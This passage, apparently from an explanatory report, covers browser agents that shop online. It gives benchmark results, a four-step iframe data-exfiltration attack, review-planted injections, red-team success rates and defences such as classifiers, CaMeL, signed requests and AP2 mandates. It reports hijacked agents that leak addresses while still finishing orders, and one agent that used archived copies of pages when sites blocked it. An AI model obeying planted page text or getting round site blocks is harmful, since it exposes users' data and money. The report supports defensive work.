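Most of the models in these live-site tests are several releases old. OpenAI's September announcement gives newer figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a desktop computer. On the tasks that need no internet access, with partial credit for unfinished work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent, Claude Opus 5 70.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7 percent. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75.

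Older models had done well on an earlier version, OSWorld-Verified. Aigazine reports a score of 75 percent for GPT-5.4, against a human reference score of 72.4 percent, and the website Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5 at 85 percent. OSWorld 2.0 uses different tasks and scoring, so its lower scores do not mean that newer models are worse.

Models have also become better at finding the right place to click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this on detailed screens from professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9 percent. Finding the right place helps only if the harness clicks where the model intended.

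Both companies released new models in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better computer use, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision, which should help agents read screenshots. The September scores therefore probably understate what the best agents can do now. They also come from tests that don't use live websites, and results on live websites depend on the site as well as the model.

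### Blocked sites, changed pages and automated judges

Some sites refuse automated visitors, and a test can either count a refusal as a failure or leave the site out. Xu and colleagues left out sites that block agents or require a login, which reduced their list from 139 to 108. Leaving these sites out makes the test a fairer measure of the agent's skill, but a user would still find them closed to the agent.

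The success rate on Han's 100 practice tasks depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The agent answered about 55 correctly in at least one of its runs. Sixteen sites were unreachable from Han's network, and excluding them would raise the rate to about 65 percent. In another 13 tasks, the official answer was out of date or used a different definition from the live site. Excluding those too would raise the rate to roughly 77 percent, although some tasks fall into more than one group.

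Dong and colleagues replace WebRetriever tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty, so two agents tested months apart may not have faced exactly the same tasks.

When sites refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes retrieved old copies of their pages from the Wayback Machine, an internet archive. An old copy may be good enough for a test task such as finding a class timetable, but it is less suitable for a purchase, because an archived price for ink could be months old.

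Researchers often use another language model to grade the results, because checking thousands of screenshots by hand is slow. Jang and colleagues compared two such judges. One that gave a single verdict on the whole run agreed with human graders 75 percent of the time, and one that checked each requirement separately agreed 93 percent of the time. The choice of judge changed GPT-5.4's score for the same runs from 21.5 percent to 33.5 percent.

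Screenshots may not show whether an agent set a filter correctly, so Dong and colleagues also gave their automated judge the requests that the browser sent to the site. The judge's verdicts matched people's in 91 percent of cases, compared with 55 to 81 percent for older methods, but it still slightly overestimated success. In the first part of WebRetriever, it put the agents' average success rate at 23.6 percent, while people put it at 21.1 percent. An office can check its own orders without an automated judge by looking at the cartridge number and total on the shop's confirmation.

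## How web pages hijack browser agents, and the defences

A browser agent can click accurately and still place the wrong order, because strangers write much of the text it reads. On the ink shop's site, these strangers include customers who post reviews, sellers who describe their products and companies that buy advertisements. Any of them could attempt a prompt injection. If it works, the agent may buy something else or carry private information from one website to another. Browsers have long stopped ordinary web pages from moving private information this way.

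### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy is the browser's rule that code from one origin cannot read or change content from another. An origin is roughly the protocol and domain name in a site's address. If the office manager has the bank's website open in one tab and an unfamiliar ink shop in another, the shop's code cannot read or change the bank's page. The policy also protects each site's cookies, and it still applies when one page displays another inside a frame, called an iframe, as shops often do for advertisements and payment forms.

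An agent can get around this policy because it reads pages and types into them much as the manager does. The manager is free to read the bank balance and type it into the shop's search box, and the browser has no reason to interfere. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe how an attacker could exploit an agent with the same freedom:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains an instruction for agents and an iframe with content from another site.
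2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The agent reads the page and the iframe, and follows the instruction to include the iframe's content in its summary.
4. Still following the instruction, the agent types the summary into a form on the attacker's page, and the form submits itself.

The browser doesn't block this attack, because the attacker's own code never reads the other site's content. This version is hard to carry out today because many sites with private information refuse to load inside another site's frame, or don't recognise the user there. In the more worrying reverse case, an advertisement in an iframe could instruct the agent to copy the page around it, which on the ink shop's site might show the office's address and past orders. In both cases, the same-origin policy protects the user's data only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

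### Tests of seven agentic browsers

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in or add-on agents. They built their own test websites and tried each agent by hand.

| Browser agent | Reads iframes from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages for the user | Followed instructions on the test page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
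| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The pair demonstrated data theft only on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, where it worked in both directions. The test behind the last column was mild because the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that Atlas would carry data between sites once it followed a page's instructions, but weaker evidence of how easily a hostile page could get it to follow them.

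For Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found only the preconditions for the attack. These agents could read the other site's content and type it into a page, but they refused the simple instructions in the test, and the researchers did not try more sophisticated ones. If an injection did succeed, all three agents and Atlas could also take actions on another site, such as submitting a form. Claude for Chrome could go further, because it can run its own JavaScript on any page or inside any iframe. The researchers showed this by asking Claude directly to run the code.

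The more restricted browsers were safer partly because they could do less. Firefox sent the model only the text of the main page, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise it. An attacker who hijacked that model could distort the summary but could not make the model type or buy anything. Edge's design was cautious in ignoring iframes, but it could still leave a gap because the agent freely read several tabs from different sites.

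These products change quickly. Chrome with Gemini, for example, gained the ability to type into pages during the study. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a guide updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### Attacks through a shop's own content

An attacker can harm a shopper using only the shop's own pages. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, a test that runs in a working copy of an online shop. The attacker could change only reviews, ratings and product details, as a real reviewer or seller could. The team tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It ran 264 attack cases three times on each of the four combinations, for 3,168 runs in total.

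Some of the cases altered the user's own request, for comparison. The indirect attacks, which planted text in the shop's content, succeeded 42 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the combination of model and agent software. Changing the model had a different effect in each agent, so neither the model nor the software alone explained the range. Results also depended on how closely the attacker's goal matched the user's, and on when the agent encountered the planted text.

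StakeBench also records whether the agent finished the user's job. Attacks on the user, such as disclosing an address or tampering with an order, succeeded in roughly half of runs, and the agent usually still finished the job. The office might receive the right cartridges at the right price and never learn that the agent had posted its delivery address in a review, because the shop's confirmation would not show it. Attacks on sellers, such as false ratings or cancelled orders, succeeded most often, and the shopper has even less reason to notice them.

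### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) both report attacks on browser agents. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the attacks. The models ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, and faced ten attempts in each scenario. The table gives results with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

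| Card | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.08 |
| July | Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| July | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 6.04 | 18 of 110 | 0.09 |
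| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64 | 10 of 110 | 0 |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 2.09 | 7 of 110 | 0 |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28 | 2 of 110 | 0 |

Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, and attackers got through at least once in 63 percent of scenarios. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded. Claude Cowork always runs some of these safeguards, so no customer uses it unprotected.

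Fable 5.1's rate includes attacks on an older model, because Anthropic passes work to an earlier Claude when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests is triggered. Opus 4.8 took over in 11 percent of the September attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 17 percent of the attempts it handled, compared with about 1 percent of the others. Passing work to the older model therefore made attacks more likely to succeed, although auto mode stopped these attacks too.

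The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the absence of successful attacks in the July card, and compared that result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. No successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the sample is too small to establish immunity. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2 percent of scenarios would still produce no successes in such a test about 7 percent of the time. For the September test, the red-teamers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode.

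Both cards compare models from several companies on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September version, the figure was 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. These results are not specific to browsers, and the other companies' models may or may not have had additional safeguards. The results also predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November.

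### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Agents have probably become much safer, but we can't tell by how much from StakeBench's 69 percent, Opus 4.8's 31.5 percent and Fable 5.1's 2.64 percent, because each test used different attacks and a different definition of success.

The same model's score can change when the test changes. Opus 5's figure on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0 percent in July to 4.8 percent in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks and began including responses from fallback models. In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker to test Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser without safeguards, and reported a rate of 8.0 percent. Opus 4.8's 31.5 percent came from a test with human expert attackers, so the two figures do not establish that the later model was four times as vulnerable.

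Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they are repeated. VentureBeat reports that, in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer's screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. With safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1 percent. On the web, one attacker can make many attempts with little effort, because every agent that visits a product page reads the same review. If 10,000 agents read a malicious review and 0.08 percent obey it, the attacker hijacks eight of them.

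Models are hardest to rank against adaptive attackers, which change their attacks in response to the defence. Gray Swan trains a program called Shade to do this. In Anthropic's September card, the usual version of Shade succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts against coding agents running Opus 5 and 9.26 percent against those running Fable 5.1. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, reversed the ranking, succeeding in 90.93 percent of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87 percent against Fable 5.1.

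Those high rates come from a harsh test. Shade was scored on the same 40 scenarios it had trained on, with 200 attempts at each. All its successes against Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model. A real attacker usually knows less about the target and risks detection with each attempt. Still, neither model had changed between the two tests, so a low rate mostly measures how well a model resists attacks people have already thought of.

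### Training the model

Developers can train a model on examples of injections so that it ignores instructions in web pages. This training stops simple attacks, as the refusals in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests illustrate, and adds little or no delay when the agent runs. It probably also accounts for much of the fall in Anthropic's unprotected browser rate, from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 percent for Opus 5.

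But training only makes a model less likely to obey instructions on a web page, and more capable models are not always more resistant. In the July test, Mythos 5 fell for 29.7 percent of attempts, while the less capable Sonnet 5 fell for under 1 percent. Opus 4.8 fell for 31.5 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 17.8 percent without it. An office that switches to a newer model can't assume its ink agent has become harder to hijack.

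### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that checks text for attacks before the agent acts on it. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseSafe* that earlier classifiers were trained on short, obvious injections and would miss those mixed in with the other content of real web pages. They created 14,719 sample pages, modelled on what a commercial browser agent with millions of users had encountered. Both harmless and hostile pages contained elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden fields, so a classifier could not score well by flagging everything unusual.

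The paper's defence, also called BrowseSafe, treats all content returned from a web page as untrusted, cleans up the page, and has a classifier check it. On the paper's own benchmark, it performed better than the existing detectors tested. General-purpose reasoning models can also do this work, but they take longer, and a browser agent may have to wait at every page. Many don't provide a score that the operator could use to trade missed attacks against false alarms, which might stop the ink agent at an ordinary product page.

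A classifier can also miss text that does not resemble an instruction, as the memory poisoning tests showed. For example, a review that falsely states that the office's printer now needs a different cartridge might look like an honest mistake.

Auto mode adds a second classifier, which checks the agent's actions instead of the text it reads. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, one in a hundred would get past both. The second layer is most useful when the action doesn't fit the task, such as sending the office's files to a stranger. It has less evidence of an attack when a hijacked agent buys the wrong ink, because the manager asked it to buy ink.

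### Confirmation before sensitive actions

An agent can ask the user before it pays, sends a message or enters a password. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, requests for confirmation often stopped their simple injections. For a monthly ink order, answering one question at the checkout would take the manager a few seconds, and the manager could notice a changed product or delivery address.

Confirmations protect less the more often they appear. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often failed to notice security warnings, and frequent requests for permission led them to approve without reading. Confirmations also cover only the actions that the designer considered sensitive, so an agent could leak the office's address by typing it into a search box, which looks harmless. If the hijacked model writes the confirmation question, it may describe the order wrongly, so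 ordinary software should show the manager the actual basket and total, as with approving memories.

### Site permissions and isolated sessions

A harness can restrict the sites an agent may open. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive categories of site, such as banking. Google's design for Gemini in Chrome uses "Agent Origin Sets", which limit the agent to origins related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are related, or whether a hostile page could influence that decision. ceLLMate enforces rules that each website supplies for agents, but it depends on website owners to write those rules correctly.

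An isolated session restricts what the agent can reach on the sites it does open. The office could run the ink agent in a separate browser that is logged in only to the shop. An injection could still send the agent to the bank's website, but the agent would find a login page there instead of the office's accounts. This setup takes some extra work, and the agent can no longer combine information from several of the manager's accounts.

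Both measures work well for the ink agent, which needs only one shop and a payment page. They work much less well for an agent that compares prices across the web, because nobody can list the sites in advance. Neither prevents an attack that stays inside the shop. An attacker who plants a hostile review there can still reach the shop account's saved address, order history and payment card, and anything the agent saves to memory can outlast the session.

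### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The defences so far accept that the model reads hostile text while it is choosing what to do. The 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, proposes a system called CaMeL that separates the two. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a protective layer around the model, intended to keep the system secure even if the model itself is compromised. For the ink order, such a design could work as follows:

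1. A planning model receives the manager's request and no web content. It writes a short program: get the price of two large Model 300 cartridges from the usual shop, and if the total is at most $60, order them for delivery to the office.
2. A second model reads the shop's page. It has no tools, and can only return the value that the program asked for, such as a price of $27.50.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the office's rules before any sensitive action.

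A review containing instructions to buy something else has no effect on the program, because the planning model never receives the review. The software can also block a value taken from the bank's site from being sent to the shop, which restores for the agent much of the protection that the same-origin policy provides for web pages.

Hostile text can still corrupt the values the second model returns. If a seller labels a standard cartridge as large, the model may return the wrong product number, and the program will order the wrong cartridge. The manager's rules can limit the damage only if someone has written one that covers the case, and writing them takes work.

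The separation is also awkward for browsing. A planning model that never receives the page can't plan for a cookie notice that covers the button or a basket that the shop has moved. If the agent may revise its plan after reading the page, hostile text can influence the revision. The design fits better where a shop offers a structured interface, which doesn't depend on page layout.

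## How websites recognise, admit or block agents

The ink shop has to protect itself too, because many of its automated visitors are harmful. Scrapers copy its prices and product descriptions, sometimes for competitors, and fraudsters use software to test stolen card numbers on small purchases. The office's agent can look like either one, since it may open several pages within seconds from a data centre and then pay $55 with a saved card. If the shop blocks the agent, it loses a paying customer. To decide whether to admit it, the shop needs to know who sent the agent and who it is working for.

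### The older signals

A site can use robots.txt, a public text file, to list which automated visitors should stay away from which pages. Websites have used it since the 1990s to direct search engines. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle* notes that it works only if AI companies choose to comply. It is also too crude for a shop that wants to admit an agent buying one cartridge but refuse the same agent when it copies the whole catalogue.

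Each request to a website also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or program making the request. Amazon's Conditions of Use, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, require agents to include "Agent/" followed by their name in this string. But the sender can put anything there, and scrapers often copy Chrome's string. The rule therefore mostly penalises agents that follow it, because giving their real name makes them easy to block.

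An IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is harder to fake, but it identifies a network rather than a customer. A remote browser shares its data centre's addresses with scrapers that rent computers there. An agent in the manager's own browser has the same office address as the manager. Scrapers can also hide among ordinary customers by sending their requests through home connections.

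CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. AI models can now solve many of them, and scrapers can pay people to solve the rest. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would admit people using stolen cards and block programs buying for regular customers. Amazon's terms forbid agents from completing CAPTCHAs or imitating the speed of human typing, so an agent that follows them has to stop at the puzzle and ask a person to take over.

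### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare began promoting in 2025, uses digital signatures to identify the operator, the company that runs the agent. A visit to the ink shop could go like this:

1. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its own website.
2. The model asks to open the shop's page. Before the request leaves, the operator's software adds the directory's location, an identifier for the key, the time, and an expiry time, perhaps one minute later.
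3. The software signs these details together with the shop's domain name. The model never handles the secret key.
4. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
5. If the signature is valid and has not expired, the shop applies whatever rule it has for that operator. It can admit the agent, slow it down or block it.

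A scraper can copy the operator's name but can't produce its signature. A dishonest shop that receives a signed request can't reuse it at the office's bank either, because the signature covers the shop's domain name. But the minimum version of the signature doesn't cover the page or the contents of an order, so a stolen signature would work elsewhere on the same site until it expired. A shop can prevent this by requiring each request to include a single-use number.

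Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and released in October 2025, adapts this method to shopping. Its signatures also cover the page and a one-time number, and carry a label that distinguishes browsing from paying. Visa vets operators before it lists their keys, so a shop can accept an agent from a company it doesn't know. The agent can also send signed details that help the shop recognise a returning customer or process the payment.

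With either system, a valid signature shows only that somebody with the operator's key sent the request. It does not show that the office manager wanted this purchase or that the agent has not been hijacked. Proving that the manager agreed to a payment requires a separate record. A signature also does not show that the operator is honest, since anyone with a website can publish a key.

The shop does gain someone to hold responsible. If one operator's agents place fraudulent orders, the shop can block that operator without blocking the others.

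Signing works best for remote browsers. An operator can't safely put its secret key in a browser on the manager's computer, because anyone who extracted the key could sign as the operator. A browser there would need its own key or have to get each signature from the operator's server.

A site can also use signatures to keep agents out more reliably. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supports Web Bot Auth in the remote browser it offers developers, while Amazon's shop is trying to exclude other companies' agents.

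### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose built-in agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in the Amazon store about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed, then started again with Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

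Amazon sued Perplexity over its agentic shopping tool in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

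In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered these accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction before it took effect.

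On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how anti-hacking law applies to such agents. The decision depended on where the parts of the system run. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of how the agent takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Since the user's own computer contacts Amazon, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's servers in the CFAA's sense, and they called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

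McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. They limited the ruling to this law and the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

The appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon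 can prove this accusation, the August ruling may protect Perplexity less, because the judges based it on the facts they had at the time.

Amazon has also acted outside court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can't see passwords, which stay in secure storage. Both companies' statements about login details could be true if a separate program fills in the passwords from that storage.

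The August ruling may not help Meta much if the two companies go to court. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Amazon could therefore argue that Meta's computers are accessing its shop, which would be harder to argue if the agent ran in a browser on the customer's laptop.

### Whether users can delegate access to their accounts

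Perplexity's argument rests on the customer's right to use the account. If the manager may log in and buy ink, the manager should also be free to choose software to do it. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that Comet enters an account only after the customer has logged in and handed over the task, so it has no barrier to get around. The civil liberties group ACLU warns in *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* that Amazon's theory would apply to any automated tool that acts for a user with the user's consent, with or without AI. That could include programs that read pages aloud or compare prices.

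Amazon replies that the account runs on its computers and contains its data, so it also has a say. It relies mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. The August ruling distinguished that case but did not overturn it.

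In its request for reconsideration, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon also argued on safety grounds that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of agents. The risk of prompt injection partly supports this argument, but Amazon's current position goes further than safety requires. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for a company that sells Amazon's goods through its own app, but it is weaker for an agent that uses a customer's existing account, because Amazon already serves that customer.

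Neither argument settles what a contract can forbid. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) lists as open questions whether terms of service should override a user's choice of agent, and whether a court would enforce terms that did. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, raises the possibility that Amazon could also pursue users. Amazon could more simply close their accounts. An office that relies on an agent should check the shop's terms first, since the August ruling gives the office no right to keep its account open.

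Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with automated buying software. Perplexity could win on the hacking claim and still lose on another.

### Shopify opens its checkouts

By contrast, Shopify, which provides websites and checkouts for independent merchants, now lets browser agents check out on the websites of all eligible merchants. In 2025 it had placed a notice in its merchants' robots.txt files that barred "buy-for-me" agents from completing a payment without a final review by a person. PYMNTS's *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (2026) reports that Shopify product manager Gil Greenberg announced the change on 28 September 2026, a week after Amazon confirmed its block on Muse.

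Because Shopify runs the checkout for so many merchants, one decision can give agents access to many shops at once. That decision applies only to eligible merchants, so the office would still have to find out whether its ink shop is one of them. Even if an agent is allowed to use the checkout, a bank or fraud filter can still reject the payment.

### Advertising, fraud and new sales

TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue for the previous year at $68 billion, about a tenth of the company's total revenue. Much of that comes from sellers who pay to place their products near the top of the search results. An agent that searches for cartridge 62 and buys the cheapest genuine one gives those sellers little reason to pay. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI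 Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon says that outside agents give customers a worse service because they bypass its personalised recommendations. Those recommendations may help some shoppers, but they also help Amazon sell more.

Shopify earns most of its money from merchants' subscriptions and from services such as payment processing, whose revenue grows with sales. So it benefits when an agent completes an order, and it has much less advertising revenue to lose. Agent companies also want open access, because an agent that can't use the largest shops is less useful.

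Fraud makes the decision harder for merchants. Suppose the ink shop earns $10 on each genuine $55 order and loses $60 on each fraudulent one, counting the stolen cartridges and a bank fee. One fraud cancels the profit from six genuine orders, so admitting agents pays only if fewer than one order in seven is fraudulent. The real threshold is lower, because card networks penalise merchants long before fraud reaches that level and some agents' users would have bought from the shop anyway. Signed requests help because they let the shop measure each operator's fraud rate instead of treating all agents as equally risky.

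A shop needs many orders from an operator to measure that operator's fraud rate, which favours large companies. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, but a small shop is unlikely to investigate hundreds of unknown operators. It will probably rely on a list from Visa or Cloudflare, or admit a few operators it already knows. A developer with fifty customers then has to persuade each shop or list provider to accept an agent with no track record, and a person who runs an open-source agent at home may have no operator to register. PPC Land quotes a prediction that agents will shop mainly through narrow partnerships that favour the large platforms.

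A shop could reduce this disadvantage by letting unknown agents browse slowly and place small orders until they have built up a record. Even large operators can be blocked. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent and, according to TechSpot, is also working to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI.

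## How an agent proves it may spend a person's money

Once a shop has let the ink agent in, the simplest way to let the agent pay is to give it the office card's number, expiry date and security code. The agent can type these into almost any checkout, and neither the shop nor the bank needs new software.

Card details work for anyone who has them, so they don't show the shop that the manager gave this agent permission to buy anything. They also don't record the scope of that permission, such as the $60 limit, or what the manager wanted to buy. The bank normally receives an amount and the shop's name, so it can't tell that the manager wanted large cartridges for a Model 300. As PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) points out, shops, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised.

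The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, adds that information in signed mandates. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore has other parties check the agent's purchases against what the user signed.

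### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase into five roles.

| Role | Job | In the ink example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and carries out the purchase | The ink agent |
| Merchant | Sets out the order and checks that the agent may buy those items | The ink shop |
| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may pay, then releases a limited means of payment | The office's digital wallet |
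| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the means of payment belongs to this order, then processes it | The shop's payment company |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what the agent wants approved and obtains consent | A confirmation screen in the wallet app |

A language model may handle messages for a shop or a payment company, but the checks must run in ordinary code. The trusted surface can't use a language model at all. One company may fill several or even all five roles. This makes AP2 easier to adopt, but if the company that runs the agent also provides the confirmation screen and the wallet, it does most of the checks on its own agent.

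AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and covers what the agent may pay. Either can be "open", meaning it sets conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", meaning it approves one particular purchase.

A hash links the two closed mandates. When the agent reaches the checkout, the shop sends it a signed record of the basket, including the items and the total. The agent's software computes a hash of that record and puts it in both mandates. If somebody raises the total from $54 to $59, the hash no longer matches. For the same reason, someone who steals the payment mandate can't use it for a different basket. The office also gets some privacy, because the wallet company can check the hash without receiving the list of items.

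A wallet company could try to work out the items by hashing every likely basket and looking for a match. The shop can prevent this by using a type of signature that includes a random number, because the hash covers the signature too. AP2's own pages are inconsistent about whether this type of signature is required, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a shopping protocol that can use AP2. One page requires it, while another accepts any signature as long as the record contains enough randomness. Software built to the stricter page might reject orders from a shop that follows the looser one.

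After the purchase, the shop issues a checkout receipt and the payment processor issues a payment receipt. Each is a signed statement of whether the order succeeded, and contains the hash of the corresponding closed mandate. The office can keep the mandates and receipts in case of a dispute, although AP2 does not determine the outcome.

### When the manager is present

If the manager is available to approve the final order, the purchase goes roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

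1. The agent fills a basket with two large Model 300 cartridges at $27 each. The shop returns a signed record of the basket with a total of $54.
2. The agent chooses a card from the office's wallet and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the manager the items, the shop, the total and the card. The manager approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
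4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet company, which checks it and returns a payment token for this order.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the hash with its latest version of the basket and asks its payment processor to charge the card.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the payment. The shop and the processor send their receipts.

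A hijacked agent can still put the wrong cartridges in the basket, but the manager may notice them in step 3. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout could often do the same job, because the manager approves the exact purchase anyway. The mandates are more useful when nobody is there to approve it.

### When the manager is away

In this mode the manager approves open mandates in advance. They contain the agent's public key, so only software with the matching secret key can use them. When the agent later finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends the open and closed mandates to the shop and the wallet company. Both check that the closed mandates satisfy every condition in the open ones.

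Suppose the manager signs a limit of $60, a list of two permitted shops and an expiry date of 15 December. The agent then attempts five orders. The last column shows what happens if the manager also names the item, using the "line items" condition in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*.

| Order | Total | Limit, shops and expiry date only | With the item named as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large Model 300 cartridges | $54 | Passes | Passes |
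| The same, with $10 express delivery | $64 | Fails | Fails |
| Two Model 200 cartridges | $58 | Passes | Fails |
| Two large Model 300 cartridges from a shop not on the list | $54 | Fails | Fails |
| Two large Model 300 cartridges, ordered on 16 December | $54 | Fails | Fails |

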